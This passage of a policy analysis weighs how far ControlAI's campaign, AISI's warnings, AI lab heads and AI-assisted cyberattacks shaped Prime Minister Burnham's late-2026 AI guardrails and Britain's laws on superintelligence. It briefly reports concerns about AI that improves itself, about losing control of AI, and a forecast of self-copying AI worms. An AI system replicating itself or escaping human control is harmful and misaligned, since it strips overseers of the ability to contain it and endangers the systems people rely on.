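| License developers and give AISI legal powers | Asks companies to be open and offers AISI's help with testing |
| Create a last-resort shutdown power | Rejected the idea in September |

ControlAI got most of what it wanted on the G20 agenda and part of what it wanted on recognition of the danger. Its other requests would have put legal limits on companies, and Burnham offered none of them. ControlAI says in its policy brief that the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body, but the Downing Street text does not mention this.

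The weakness of voluntary testing was already clear by then. In September Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it, according to Mondaq. A licensing law would have made that decision illegal, but Burnham was asking companies to cooperate voluntarily.

Donald Trump may also be an obstacle, because the G20 normally works by consensus and the United States could block the compact or weaken its wording. The Associated Press contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham said the world could not wait for the summit a year away. AISI was due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

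The four guardrails fall far short of Miotti's standard. They do not explicitly require companies even to slow down, a step he had already rejected as too weak.

### Other explanations for the change

Burnham's stated reasons are the best evidence of what shaped his view. According to 10 Downing Street, it came from conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI laboratories. The text does not mention ControlAI, Sobel or his bill. Governments do not always name the campaigners who influenced them, but ministers had quoted campaigners when announcing new deepfake laws, so the omission is mild evidence against a large role for ControlAI.

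AISI's letter is the most direct cause, since Burnham quoted its conclusion to the committee. ControlAI can hardly claim to have created AISI's concern, because Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023, a year before the briefings on superintelligence began. The Star reports that the institute grew out of a meeting at which Sam Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told Sunak how quickly AI was advancing. According to Associated Press, AISI's budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart receives. AISI also tests unreleased models, so it can give a prime minister information that no campaign group has.

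Company heads still had direct access to Burnham, who spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on the day Burnham gave evidence, according to Associated Press. The company heads had different aims from ControlAI's, which may help explain why Burnham talked about testing and transparency rather than a ban. Coxon, speaking from outside the companies, told BBC Newsnight that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some of them possibly involving AI worms that copy themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

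Cyberattacks gave Burnham a more immediate reason to act. A few days before the hearing, an attack had forced some services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said that attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on such attacks, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A minister would have had to respond to these attacks even if no one had campaigned against superintelligence. The attacks explain the spending on cyber defences better than they explain the warning about AI that improves itself, which came from AISI.

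Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, added to the pressure in September by calling for a new AI bill to deal with the scale and seriousness of threats to human rights. Its report probably had a limited effect on the November statement, because Burnham did not offer a bill and his guardrails do not mention human rights. The report also had some connection to the campaign, as Mondaq quotes Sobel alongside it as saying that no country had a suitable approach to AI. A United Nations scientific panel had also warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's progress, Yeni Şafak reports.

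The timing also supports these explanations. ControlAI had made much the same case since late 2024, but ministers' wording hardly changed until after the incidents of summer 2026. The strongest evidence that the campaigns had some influence is the G20 promise, since Sobel and the signatories of the September letter had already asked for something similar. But any government worried about AI would have thought of using the G20 presidency, and Sunak had already held a summit on the same subject. ControlAI's briefing for the prime minister's office is also weak evidence, because it took place while Starmer was still prime minister.

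The campaign may have helped indirectly. By the time Burnham spoke, dozens of politicians from several parties had publicly expressed worry about losing control of AI, which probably made it easier for a prime minister to do the same without looking eccentric. No document or minister's account shows that Burnham took this into account, and Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings would have had a similar effect.

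Some politicians who share ControlAI's worry about superintelligence avoid its call for a ban, though without attacking the group. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote a letter in September calling for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". His letter therefore accepted that companies would build it. Burnham told the committee that AI was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

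### Law

Britain had no law on superintelligence by early December 2026. Sobel's bill lacked government support and was queued behind other bills, and ministers had rejected the shutdown power. ControlAI's ideas had reached Parliament as an amendment and a bill, which is further than most groups of its size get, but neither had changed any company's legal duties.

The government was still trying to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had wanted to amend. The bill would require data centres to follow security rules and providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties should make it harder to break into important computers, but they do not limit what AI companies may build. Burnham's government planned its own amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services.
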